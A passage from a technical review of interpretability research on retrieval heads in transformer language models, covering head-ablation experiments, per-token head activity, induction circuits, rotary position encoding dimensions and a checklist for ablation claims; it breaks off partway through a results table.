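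The second task must leave room for the score to fall. GPT-2 small already got none of the arithmetic problems right, so its accuracy would have stayed at zero whatever Huang removed. When accuracy is near 100 percent, it may not fall either, because the model can become much less sure of an answer and still give it. Huang used the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy because it can change in both cases.

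### Removing retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues masked heads in order of retrieval score and tested the models on new needles. With about 50 heads masked, roughly 5 percent of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50. Masking the same number of random heads lowered the scores much less.

The models failed gradually as more retrieval heads were masked. In one test, the needle was that the best way to enjoy San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in good weather. With some of the retrieval heads masked, the model's answer still included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them masked, the answer was the Golden Gate Bridge. The answers remained fluent throughout. They typically became incomplete once Wu and colleagues had masked the heads with scores above 0.4, which suggests that the weaker heads could still recover part of the needle.

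Wu and colleagues also tested one of the models, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, on a more realistic task, answering questions that GPT-4 wrote about news articles too recent to be in the model's training data. Masking retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, by 9.2 and 23.1 percent in the two results they report. Masking random heads made no significant difference. The losses were much smaller than on the needle test, perhaps because an article often repeats its main facts or makes them easy to guess.

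Masking retrieval heads greatly lowered scores on MMLU, GSM8K and MuSiQue when the model reasoned step by step, but barely changed them when it gave only an answer. Wu and colleagues' explanation is that a model writing out its reasoning keeps going back to the question, while one that answers immediately draws mostly on what it has memorised. With the heads masked, the model overlooked important details in the question. But the drop could also be smaller without written steps if the model already does poorly on mathematics that way, since its score then has less room to fall.

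A GSM8K problem is only a few sentences long, so these heads evidently retrieve nearby text as well as distant text. The needle test finds heads that can retrieve distant text, but it doesn't show that they retrieve only distant text.

Bayram's knockout experiment, published in June 2026, gives the clearest results for a text model. With all its heads active, OLMo-2-7B always correctly repeated a five-character passphrase hidden in texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens. Zeroing its 87 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, while zeroing 87 random non-retrieval heads left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy only to 0.58, and zeroing 58 random heads again made no difference.

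The partial result in Qwen could mean that other heads took over or that the test missed some retrieval heads. The second is a serious possibility because Bayram's two ways of scoring heads agreed much less in Qwen than in OLMo. The scoring is also strict, since one wrong character makes an answer wrong. A score of zero could mean that the model can't find the passphrase, or that it is too damaged to write any random string. Testing the model on a task that doesn't need retrieval would separate these two explanations. Gema and colleagues, for example, found that removing their top heads left simple arithmetic nearly intact.

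The damage from removing heads depends on which heads are chosen. When Zhang and colleagues pruned the 32 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with the highest QRscore, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Pruning the top 32 by Wu's score did much less damage, even though that score comes from the needle test. So if a model still works after one list of "retrieval heads" is removed, that doesn't show that its retrieval is spread across many heads. The list may be wrong or too short. The number of heads also mattered when Bayram disabled only part of each head in Qwen2.5-14B. Accuracy fell by 0.045 when this was done to 30 percent of the model's retrieval heads, and by 0.975 when it was done to all of them.

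Two recent studies used the stricter control. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, tested models that take in sound and video as well as text. They hid a six-digit number in a long video, either spoken or displayed for one second, and asked the model for it. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B got the spoken number right 98.3 percent of the time. It never got it right when they zeroed the top 5 percent of heads, but it still scored 96.9 percent when they zeroed the same number of random heads from the same layers. They had chosen the top heads using separate examples, so the result doesn't come from selecting and testing heads on the same data.

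But the same experiment casts doubt on how specialised the heads are. Fourteen heads were among the top 20 for both spoken and displayed numbers. Removing these fourteen lowered scores on eight other tests, including document questions and visual mathematics, by more than removing random heads from the same layers did. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, the intact model scored 72.5 percent, and removing the fourteen lowered that by 22.3 points more than removing random heads did. These tests may also require the model to find the relevant part of an image, so the heads could still be specialised for retrieval. It is hard to find a task that needs no retrieval but is difficult enough to be informative.

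In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models count records scattered through about 10,000 tokens and disabled heads only where the model was about to write the total, which left its earlier processing of the text intact. Removing 32 retrieval heads changed Qwen3-8B's count by an average of 54.5 percent of the true number, compared with 4.0 percent for random heads from the same layers. For six heads in Google's Gemma-4-E4B, the figures were 24.7 and 6.0 percent.

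When the models listed the records one by one before giving the total, some heads attended to the next record on the list instead of spreading their attention over all the records. Shan and colleagues scored heads separately for the two modes. In Qwen3-8B, they selected 128 heads for the listing mode, four times as many as for the other. The heads a model needs may therefore depend on how it does a task.

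### Which heads work on each token

All these experiments use a fixed list of heads, usually made by averaging each head's score over many texts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, instead looked at each generated token separately. They applied Wu's rule without averaging, counting a head as active for a token if its most-attended position lies in the needle and holds the token the model is generating. The needle was a long random string, and a correct answer had to contain all of it.

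Overlap is again the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in either. The fixed top 20 are the heads that score highest on average:

| Model | Heads active per token | Different heads active at least once | Overlap with the fixed top 20 | Overlap between consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 of 1,024 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 of 672 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
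| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 of 1,152 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 of 1,600 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 of 768 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Depending on the model, 6 to 20 heads are active for an average token, or about 0.4 to 1.8 percent of the model's heads. Over a whole set of answers, 11 to 36 percent of heads are active at least once. The number of active heads also varies a great deal from token to token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the standard deviation is 7.7, more than half the average.

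Lin and colleagues conclude that the active heads are not drawn from a fixed group, even a somewhat larger one. They point out that the overlap gets smaller as the fixed list gets longer, falling to 0.12 in Llama-3.1-8B when the list has 100 heads. However, this measure has to fall as the list grows. If 13 heads are active and all of them are on a list of 100, the overlap is 13 divided by 100, or 0.13. The published figures are close to this limit in every model:

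| Model | Overlap with the fixed top 100 | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.124 | 0.130 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.180 | 0.202 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.061 | 0.062 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.061 | 0.061 |

So nearly all the heads active for a given token are among the fixed top 100. A similar calculation suggests that roughly two thirds of them are in the top 20. Many of the 238 different heads in Llama-3.1-8B must therefore be active only rarely. These numbers are consistent with a stable pool of up to about a hundred heads, with a different handful active for each token.

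This also helps reconcile Lin's results with those of Wu and colleagues, who found 12 heads in one model and 36 in another that copied something from the needle in every test. A head that copies one word in ten in every test would count as always active by Wu's measure but as inactive for most tokens by Lin's. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) reports that the retrieval scores of individual heads are also very consistent across documents in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters. A head's average score can be stable even if its activity changes with every token.

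### Whether the momentary heads are irreplaceable

Lin and colleagues also claim that a fixed set of heads cannot replace the ones active at a particular moment. To test this, they generated every token twice. The first time, they recorded which heads were active and discarded the token. The second time, they masked those heads. For comparison, they masked the same average number of heads, taken either from the top of the fixed list or at random.

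In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the momentary heads brought accuracy close to zero for most text lengths and needle positions. Masking the fixed list did clearly less damage. Masking the momentary heads also did more damage than masking the fixed list on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. For that test, a head counted as active if, leaving aside attention sinks and nearby text, enough of its attention went to the relevant facts.

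On the needle test, however, the comparison is unequal because the first run has already revealed the answer. A head joins the momentary group only if it is attending to the token the model is about to write, so masking that group removes the heads most likely to be supporting the right token at that point. The fixed list is chosen without this information. We would expect masking the momentary group to do more damage even if every head in the pool could do the same job and the model happened to use a different few each time.

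The two methods also mask different numbers of heads. When 30 heads are active for a difficult token, the adaptive procedure masks all 30, while the fixed list always masks about 13, the average. Because one wrong character spoils the answer, a procedure that adapts at every step has many chances to cause an error.

In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues masked only *k* of the momentary heads in texts of 5,000 tokens and checked whether other heads took their place. From *k* = 5 upwards, between 4.5 and 7 heads from the fixed top 20 became active instead. These figures are the highest number at any one token in an answer, averaged over answers, so at most tokens there were probably fewer. Accuracy still fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by *k* = 20.

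Other heads can therefore replace some of the missing ones, but not enough. An average of 13 heads are active per token, so with *k* = 20 the procedure would remove every active head for most tokens. The experiment shows that the model cannot retrieve after losing all the heads that were retrieving, but not whether those particular heads were special.

A fairer test would choose the heads before the model predicts a token. Lin and colleagues' results suggest this is possible, since the model's final state at one token is strongly related to the pattern of active heads at the next. The best linear combinations of the two had a correlation of 0.93. One could use the final state at the previous token to predict the active heads, mask them, and compare the effect with that of masking the same number of heads from the fixed list.

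The closest existing evidence comes from a practical application, in which Lin and colleagues used five heads to select useful parts of the context for HotpotQA questions. They chose the heads either from a fixed list or with a small network that predicts which heads will be active. In Llama-3.1-8B, 45.6 percent of answers were correct with the predicted heads and 39.8 percent with the fixed ones. The predicted heads were ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points in three other models, but 4.4 points behind in Llama-3.2-3B. If momentary heads were irreplaceable, the predicted heads should have had a larger and more consistent advantage.

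### Other tasks and other models

If a model has a common pool of retrieval heads, removing the heads that matter for one task should also hurt others. Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues tested this in *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks* (ICML 2026), using eight tasks that each required the model to extract a particular kind of fact from annual reports that American companies file with the securities regulator. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they ranked heads by a query-focused score on each task, removed the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight.

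Within a model, switching off heads chosen on one task also hurt performance on the others, which supports the idea that tasks share a common pool of heads. *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024) found that retrieval scores vary more across tasks, with noticeable differences between question answering and citing the right document in a summary, so some heads seem to serve only certain tasks. Both results can hold if tasks share many of their strongest heads and differ in the weaker ones.

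Anand and colleagues then tested whether the pattern carries over between models. For example, removing the heads for finding a company's auditor might do the most damage in one model, while in another it might be removing the heads for finding its revenue. After adjusting for the number of heads removed, the damage from removing each task's heads in one model accounted for only 2 to 15 percent of the variation in another. The models agreed better on which tasks suffer, with one model accounting for 18 to 59 percent of the variation in another.

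One plausible explanation is that some facts are harder for any model to extract, so accuracy on them falls first whichever retrieval heads are switched off. How retrieval is divided among the heads would depend more on the individual model. But three models give only three pairs to compare, and the ranges are wide.

In the same study, Anand and colleagues restored the outputs that the removed heads had produced in the intact model. This recovered much of the probability that the right answer had lost in the ablation, and in some cases nearly all of it. Restoring the outputs of low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not. The retrieval heads' outputs therefore carry information about the answer, and removing them does more than disrupt the model generally.

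*Global Context Guidance for Diffusion Large Language Models*, from November 2026, tested LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, which fills in blanks in a text. The test used artificial documents with a blank in the middle and evidence on both sides. The study found that removing the farthest-reading quarter of heads in each layer hurt performance more than removing the nearest-reading quarter, and that the gap widened with distance.

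This design has two advantages over most needle experiments. Both groups contain the same number of heads from every layer, so differences between layers can't explain the result. General disruption is also an unlikely explanation, because it should affect the use of nearby and distant evidence alike, but the damage grows with distance. The ranking of heads by how far away they read was also nearly the same across texts, with an average correlation of 0.94 over 700 samples.

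A quarter of all heads is not a small group, but the heads that matter most are probably fewer, because removing the far-reading heads from one layer at a time had very different effects in different layers. The study found similar trends in two other diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-1.5. These models can attend to later text as well as earlier text, which suggests that dependence on far-reading heads doesn't require generating text from left to right.

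### A checklist for ablation claims

Anyone who says that a model needs certain heads for retrieval should be able to show the following.

- The code removes only the intended heads. Huang's tests check that every other head's slice stays unchanged before the output matrix, and that the model returns exactly to normal afterwards.
- The examples used to choose the heads are separate from those used to test them. For heads chosen token by token, the choice must not depend on the answer.
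- Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers does much less damage. Several random draws are better than one.
- The result holds for more than one group size, with both zeros and averages. A null result from a single head, or from a third of the suspected heads, is weak evidence.
- The score has room to move. If accuracy is near zero or near 100 percent, the probability of the right answer is a better measure.
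- A task that doesn't depend on retrieval mostly survives the same removal.
- Putting the heads' outputs back restores the answer. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) goes further and inserts a head's output into a prompt that asks a different question, to see whether the original answer becomes more likely.
- If two scores give different lists, the heads they share and the heads on only one list get separate tests. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) does this for models that retrieve from images, where two lists of 100 heads had between 35 and 47 in common.
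- For a claim about long-range retrieval, the damage grows as the evidence moves further away.
- For a claim that a few heads do most of the work, the other heads can lose their access to distant text without much harm. Removing the retrieval heads can't establish this, because a model may need them and many others as well. DuoAttention comes closer, since it leaves the chosen heads alone and confines the rest to sinks and recent tokens.

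## How a retrieval head finds and copies distant text

The usual account of how a retrieval head finds one sentence among thousands of tokens has three steps. First, as the model reads a passage, heads in early layers copy information about each token's neighbours into that token's running state, which is then used to compute the token's key. Second, much later in the text, a head in a higher layer produces a query that matches this key. Third, that head copies the matched token's value into the current token's running state, which raises the probability of the answer. Switching off a retrieval head shows that the model depends on it but doesn't reveal these steps, which researchers have traced in full only for the simple case of repeated phrases in very small models.

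### Completing a repeated phrase

Suppose a story contains the words "under the third blue stone", and "blue" appears again 3,000 tokens later. A model that uses the earlier passage should predict "stone". A head that only matched the word "blue" would attend to the earlier "blue" instead of the token after it, "stone".

Elhage and colleagues worked out how two-layer models without feed-forward networks solve this. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from every token to the one before it and copies across information about what it finds. In the second layer, an induction head computes its keys from that copied information, so each key describes the token before it:

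| Token in the early passage | What its key describes | Matches the query from the later "blue"? |
|---|---|---|
| third | comes after "the" | no |
| blue | comes after "third" | no |
| stone | comes after "blue" | yes |

The induction head therefore attends to "stone", copies its value and raises the probability of "stone" as the next word. If the text has no earlier "blue", the head attends to its attention sink instead. Elhage and colleagues found both parts of this mechanism in the heads' weights. The query and key matrices matched identical tokens, and the value and output matrices raised the probability of the attended token. The heads also completed repeated sequences of random tokens, so they were not relying on memorised phrases.

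Only the induction head has to attend across 3,000 tokens. The previous-token head attends just one token back, but the retrieval would fail without it.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested the first step by building it into the architecture. They replaced each token's key with a mixture of its own key and the previous token's:

k′ⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

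Olsson and colleagues trained models in which each attention head mixes a token's key with the previous token's key, in a proportion the head learns. This mixing does the previous-token head's job, so one layer should be enough for induction. Ordinary one-layer models do not show the sharp improvement in using earlier text that deeper models show during training, but one-layer models with mixed keys did. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads also eliminated almost all of the benefit that later tokens get from a longer context. Olsson and colleagues ran no such ablations on their large models, where the evidence is mainly correlational.

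Some induction heads in the 13-billion-parameter model did more than copy text literally. One attended from a French or German sentence to the word in the English version whose translation should come next. Another handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. This head put about 65 percent of its attention from each colon on earlier lines of the same type. Its keys and queries must therefore have contained information that lower layers had computed about the words, such as that July is a month.

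### From a repeated phrase to a question

In a needle test, the text might contain "The secret passphrase is 7KQ2M" and end with a question about the passphrase. The last token before the answer may be a colon or the word "is", which could have appeared hundreds of times before. Looking for what followed it last time would not help, so the query has to contain something from the question. Bayram distinguishes induction heads, which respond to local repetition, from retrieval heads, which fetch the information needed to answer a question, and says the two need not be the same heads.

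Retrieval heads can also be induction heads. Once the model has written "7", the rest of the passphrase is a repeated sequence that an induction head could complete. The thirteen stable reader heads that Oskin found in Mistral-7B all behave partly like induction heads, giving more attention to a token when a longer run of text before it matches the current text. One head in layer 18 gave 21 times its average attention at that distance to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current token, and 176 times when the last two tokens matched.

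Oskin also tested when a model connects a question to a distant passage. The right passage gave a seven-digit code for a key word, and three decoy passages had the same format. Oskin hid the right passage until a chosen point in the question. Mistral-7B gave the right code in 75 of 81 cases when the passage became visible one token before the key word, but never when it became visible one token after. The passage also had to remain available afterwards. In a similar test, removing it just before the model wrote the digits reduced the number of correct answers from 8 out of 8 to none.

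The model seems to select the passage while reading the question, then return to it to copy the digits. That would help explain why scoring heads during the question identifies different heads than scoring them during the answer. But Oskin hid the passage from every head at once, so the experiment cannot show which heads select it. Early selection may also matter less when nothing competes with the passage. Without decoys, Mistral-7B still gave 8 of 16 codes in one version of the test when the passage became visible only at the token that predicts the first digit. In another version, it gave none of 28 when the passage appeared just after the key word.

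### Fast and slow pairs at a distance

The query has to match the key however far apart they are, and rotary position encoding makes this difficult, because the distance affects how well each pair of dimensions lines up. Suppose a query and a key point the same way in one pair before the rotation, and each has length one there. The pair then adds cos(gΔ) to the attention score (before the division by √d), where g is the pair's rotation per token in radians and Δ is the distance in tokens. With round numbers for the fastest and slowest pairs in the standard setting, the contributions are:

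| Distance in tokens | Fast pair, g = 1 | Slow pair, g = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3,000 | −0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3,001 | −0.71 | 0.96 |
| 3,002 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 3,003 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 30,000 | −0.60 | −0.99 |

If the answer moves from 3,000 to 3,003 tokens back, the fast pair goes from lowering the score by nearly its maximum to raising it by nearly its maximum. A head could learn to compensate for one particular distance, but an answer may be at any distance. The slow pair contributes 0.96 throughout the range from 3,000 to 3,003 tokens, so the head can use it to compare content.

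A previous-token head depends on the fast pairs. Barbero and colleagues show that one can be built by using the same vector for every key and rotating it back by one step to make every query. The query and key then line up perfectly at a distance of one token, and the fast pairs make the score fall quickly at other distances. Gemma 7B's previous-token heads closely resemble this construction. Barbero and colleagues also prove that a head without positional encoding cannot produce this pattern, because it cannot distinguish two copies of the same token. Retrieval therefore depends on the fast pairs for its first step and the slow pairs for its second.

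Slow pairs fail too if the text is long enough, as the last row of the table shows. Barbero and colleagues prove that, in a sufficiently long text, a head with a single rotating pair cannot reliably concentrate its attention on a target token at every possible position. Llama 3 postpones the problem by slowing the slowest pair to roughly one radian per 500,000 tokens, which raises its contribution at 30,000 tokens from −0.99 to almost 1. Another option is to leave the slowest pairs unrotated. When Barbero and colleagues did this for the slowest quarter of pairs in a 2-billion-parameter model, perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 4.463 to 4.441. They trained and tested the model on texts of only 8,000 tokens, which are too short to show whether this helps with much longer ones.

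### Zeroing the slow dimensions

In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) tested this reasoning first in a toy model that learned queries, keys and values for retrieving items from random sets. With rotary encoding, removing the fast dimensions hardly affected the model, while removing the slow ones greatly increased its errors. This difference disappeared without rotary encoding.

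They then gave three language models questions with 20 documents each, only one of which contained the answer. They selected the heads that put more than half of their attention on the instruction and documents while the model processed the question and answer, leaving out attention on the opening marker. In those heads, they zeroed 32 of the 128 dimensions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three positions of the right document:

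| Dimensions zeroed | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

If the slow dimensions matter because of distance, removing them should do less harm when the right document is close to the question. This was true for Llama and OLMo. Zeroing only the 16 slowest dimensions cut Llama's accuracy from 60.5 to 13.8 percent when the answer was in the first document, but raised it slightly when the answer was in the last one, next to the question. Qwen lost about 40 points wherever the right document was, so its heads seem to need these dimensions for nearby text as well.

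Chiang and Yogatama did not zero random dimensions or test other heads for comparison. Bayram added both controls. In OLMo-2-7B, Bayram zeroed dimensions in the 30 highest-scoring retrieval heads and measured how often the model recalled a passphrase from 4,096 tokens of text:

| Dimensions zeroed per head, of 128 | Recall, slowest dimensions | Recall, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
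| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

Zeroing 32 slow dimensions nearly eliminated recall, while zeroing 32 random ones hardly changed it. A random set of 32 contains about eight of the 32 slowest, so the heads can evidently lose a quarter of the slowest dimensions with little effect on recall.

Bayram ran the other controls with 16 dimensions, where the effect is much smaller. Zeroing the 16 slowest dimensions in the same number of other heads from the same layers left recall at 1.00, and so did zeroing the 16 fastest dimensions in the retrieval heads. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 0.9 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing 16 slow dimensions cut recall to 0.31 but also raised perplexity by 10 percent, so the damage there was less specific to retrieval.

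Zeroing slow dimensions lowered recall in all five models that Bayram tested. In Mistral-7B, however, the same change to control heads, which were supposedly unrelated to retrieval, at first lowered recall at least as much. Bayram then selected heads by their attention while the model wrote the answer. Zeroing the slow dimensions of these heads eliminated recall, and changing the control heads no longer affected it. The first selection had probably missed many of Mistral's retrieval heads.

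Oskin ran the opposite experiment on Mistral-7B, keeping only the slow dimensions. With just the 15 slowest of 64 pairs left in every key more than 1,024 tokens back, the model still found all 38 codes planted in 8,000-token documents. When similar codes competed in a 32,000-token text, the model answered correctly all 16 times with the 22 slowest pairs and 14 times with the 15 slowest. With only the 15 fastest pairs, it got none of 30 right, but this also destroyed the attention sink, so the failure can't be attributed to poor matching alone.

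### Why position hardly matters

Slow dimensions might help retrieval by giving a head the rough position of a distant token, which is how Bayram interprets the results. Or, as Barbero and colleagues suspect, they might help because small changes in position barely affect them, which leaves the comparison of content intact.

Oskin's experiments favour the second explanation, at least in Mistral-7B. Oskin changed the positions recorded for stored keys without changing the text. Across 25 such changes, the model found all 300 planted codes every time, even when every distant key had the same position. In another test, Oskin placed everything beyond the latest 8,192 tokens at a single position. The model still found 14 of 16 codes, the same number as with ordinary attention.

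Retrieval has limits, mostly beyond the model's 32,768-token context window. Mistral-7B still found 96 percent of the codes when a code's recorded position was moved 60,000 tokens back, but only 21 percent at 100,000 tokens. Retrieval also failed at distance zero, the current token's own position.

If distant tokens can all share one position and the model still reproduces seven-digit codes correctly, it must get the tokens' order from somewhere else. Oskin concludes that the keys and values already contain it. As the model processes a passage, local heads use the fast dimensions to distinguish neighbouring tokens and write this information into each token's state. Consistent with this, when all distant positions were made equal, Mistral-7B correctly identified which of two distant items came first in 75 percent of 40 cases, against 50 percent for guessing.

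### Matching by word and by description

Distant matches did depend on wording in Oskin's tests. A passage might give a code for "the cat", and the question might ask either for the cat's code or for the pet's. The second version describes the item without sharing any content word with the passage. Three decoys had the same format, and the models had full attention over the whole text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

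| Question and distance | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens | 95.1 | 88.9 | 98.8 |
| Description, 3,000 tokens | 71.6 | 60.5 | 97.5 |
| Description, 5,000 tokens | 63.0 | 44.4 | 84.0 |
| Description, 20,000 tokens | not reported | 17.3 | 75.3 |
| Description, far end of the context | 7.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Exact word, far end of the context | 88.9 | 93.8 | 93.9 |

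The longest distance is 32,000 tokens for Mistral and 128,000 for the Llama models. All three models could connect a description to its item at short range, so they had the necessary knowledge. The larger model could still do this over much longer distances, but failed completely at 128,000 tokens.

It's not clear why models find a passage less reliably from a description than from its exact words. Distance isn't the whole explanation, because Mistral-7B answered correctly in only 1 of 25 cases with descriptions, compared with 24 of 25 with exact words, even when the passage was presented as if it were about 8,000 tokens back, with less competing text. When Oskin let the model first write down what the description referred to, correct answers rose from 9 to 56 out of 81 in Mistral-7B and from 13 to 61 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model could then use the word it had written to find the passage.

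These models are old, and the tests used one kind of planted fact. Llama-3.1-8B's test at the longest distance also used a different background text than its tests at shorter distances. Still, the pattern fits the NoLiMa results. A head that passes an ordinary needle test may fail when the question and the text use different words.

### Gather heads and aggregate heads

An induction head's key needs to describe only one preceding token, but answering a question often requires matching a whole sentence. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) describes how two heads can do this together. A gather head condenses a stretch of text into its last token, and an aggregate head in a later layer collects the condensed versions and gives the most weight to the relevant one.

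They illustrate this with multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1-8B. Each option ends with a line break. A gather head in layer 16 attends from each line break to the words of the option before it. An aggregate head in layer 17 then attends from the end of the prompt to the line breaks, mostly to the one after the correct option, which helps the model produce the right letter.

To isolate these heads, Bick and colleagues deleted the last 14 of the model's 32 layers and all the other heads in layers 16 and 17. The remaining model still scored 66.3 percent on MMLU. Without the gather head it scored 24.4 percent, and without the aggregate head it scored 25.6 percent, both about what guessing would give. They also restricted the gather head to attending within each option and the aggregate head to the final tokens of the options. Accuracy stayed the same, which is good evidence that the information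 follows this route.

A single head matters so much here partly because the pruning removed any other heads that could do its job. In one test, the complete model received a list of 20 words, each with a number, and had to return one of the numbers. Removing the gather head lowered accuracy from 85.6 to 76 percent, and removing the aggregate head lowered it to 62 percent.

Bick and colleagues used this word-and-number task to find more such heads, then removed them from the complete model in groups. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning problems. The knowledge tests compare the probabilities of whole answers, so the model doesn't have to look up a letter:

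| Heads removed from Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Knowledge tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.1 | 27.3 | 45.1 | 68.5 |
| 10 | 61.9 | 21.7 | 37.7 | 67.1 |
| 20 | 38.1 | 9.4 | 29.2 | 64.8 |
| 30 | 38.7 | 7.8 | 29.0 | 64.4 |

Removing 20 of the model's 1,024 heads eliminated most of its advantage over guessing on MMLU, which people usually treat as a test of knowledge. The question format seems to be responsible. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, removing 20 heads lowered accuracy from 54.9 to 47.3 percent when the model compared whole answers, but from 84.3 to 49.3 percent when it replied in a conversation. The published comparison didn't include removing random heads as a control, but the small losses on the knowledge tests make general damage an unlikely explanation.

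Bick and colleagues also argue that MMLU depends more on retrieval than on knowledge, because their pruned model did well on it while scoring only 39.1 percent on the knowledge tests. This argument is less convincing, because a model cannot work out which option is correct by finding the letter beside it. The pruned model must still have had much of the necessary knowledge, and it may have scored poorly on the knowledge tests because deleting its last 14 layers left it unable to judge whole answers. The heads are necessary for a good MMLU score but not sufficient.

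The mechanism also helps explain a weakness of recurrent language models, which compress everything they have read into a fixed-size memory. Bick and colleagues trained the layers of one such model separately to imitate those of Llama-3.1-8B. The model scored 64 percent on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69, but only 33 percent on MMLU, where Llama scored 67. Replacing one of its heads with Llama's aggregate head from layer 17 raised its MMLU score to 44 percent, and adding a second head from that layer raised it to 50. Most replacements of other layers had little effect or lowered the score.

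These questions are all short, so they show how a few heads can collect information, but not whether the same heads do this across thousands of tokens.

### What the earlier layers must supply

A retrieval head can match only what earlier layers have put into a token's key, and copy only what they have put into its value. Oskin's evidence about keys comes from the weights of Mistral-7B, where 167 of 248 heads that read distant keys had their strongest source of input in the first two layers. These source heads gave 0.49 of their attention to the previous token, compared with 0.018 for heads in general, as we would expect from the induction circuit. But Oskin did not switch off the early heads to see whether distant retrieval failed, so their role in large models is still an inference.

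An experiment by Oskin supports the value's role in copying. Oskin left the keys of a distant passage unchanged and replaced its values with approximations calculated outside the model. The heads still put between 70 and 99 percent of their distant attention on the right passage, but the model produced none of the 16 codes. Finding a passage and copying from it are therefore separate steps, and the model can answer incorrectly even when its heads attend to the right passage.

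The approximations failed even though the model can compute usable values from very little text. Oskin had it process a single passage with nothing before it, then inserted the resulting keys and values into the context of a long document. The model retrieved all 16 codes at 32,000 tokens, all 16 at 128,000 and all 14 at a million. For these passages, the earlier layers needed only nearby text to prepare the passage for retrieval, and only the later heads had to attend to distant tokens. But a planted code is unusually self-contained. If a passage said only "she left it there", the earlier layers would first need information about who she was, what she left and where, which might be thousands of tokens away.

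## Why retrieval settles in a few heads

Before training, the heads in a layer differ only in their random starting weights, and any of them could learn to fetch distant text. There are five plausible explanations for why only a few do most of the retrieval, and all could be partly true: few tokens need distant text, each head has only one set of matching weights, training favours heads that are already active, models learn the most useful patterns first, and measurement methods exaggerate how concentrated retrieval is. The best evidence is that a model's main retrieval heads are mostly in place before it is trained on long texts, but this is better evidence about which heads retrieve than about why there are so few.

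### Few tokens need distant text

Most words are predictable from the text just before them. If distant text is therefore rarely useful, a model should use it little overall, but more on tasks such as summarising a long article. Luo and colleagues found both patterns in a retrained OLMo-2 model. With a 256-token window, it used the full context for only 6.7 percent of token-and-head decisions.

This doesn't explain why retrieval concentrates in a few heads, because the average would be the same if every head used the full context equally often. In Luo and colleagues' model, one head used the full context for about 90% of tokens and another for less than 0.5%, so something else must make the heads unequal.

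Rarity could still contribute indirectly. A pattern that helps with only a few tokens barely lowers the average loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to devote many heads to it. One could test this by training identical models on texts that differ in the share of tokens that depend on distant context. If rarity keeps the group of retrieval heads small, the group should grow as that share rises. If it stays the same size, rarity affects only how often those heads retrieve.

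### One set of matching weights per head

A head uses the same query and key matrices for every token and produces only one set of attention weights per query, so it is hard for one head to read the previous token and find a distant name at the same time. Suppose being the previous token adds 8 to a token's score, and matching the name adds 6. If we ignore all other tokens, the previous token gets 88 percent of the weight. If the match adds 10 instead, the previous token gets only 12 percent, so training the head to do one job better makes it worse at the other.

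The conflict is only partial, because a head's query changes from token to token. A head can do one job for some tokens and another for others, as several heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 do, but all its jobs have to share the same 64 or 128 dimensions. If this explanation is right, local and distant reading will tend to separate, and heads with more dimensions available for matching will retrieve better. The retrieving group wouldn't have to be small, since splitting the heads evenly between local and distant reading would also avoid the conflict.

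*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi, 2026) tested the effect of head width by training models from scratch with either many narrow heads or a few wide ones. In three quarters of the layers, every head had a 512-token window. Only the heads in the remaining layers, which had the full context, differed between models. The models in the first three rows of the table have essentially the same number of parameters, computation and key-value cache size. The models have 0.6 billion parameters, and the scores are averages on the synthetic RULER tests at lengths from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. Retrieval heads are those that score at least 0.1 by Wu's method.

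| Full-context heads per layer | Query and key width | Value width | RULER score | Retrieval heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 128 | 31.3 | 7.0 of 96 |
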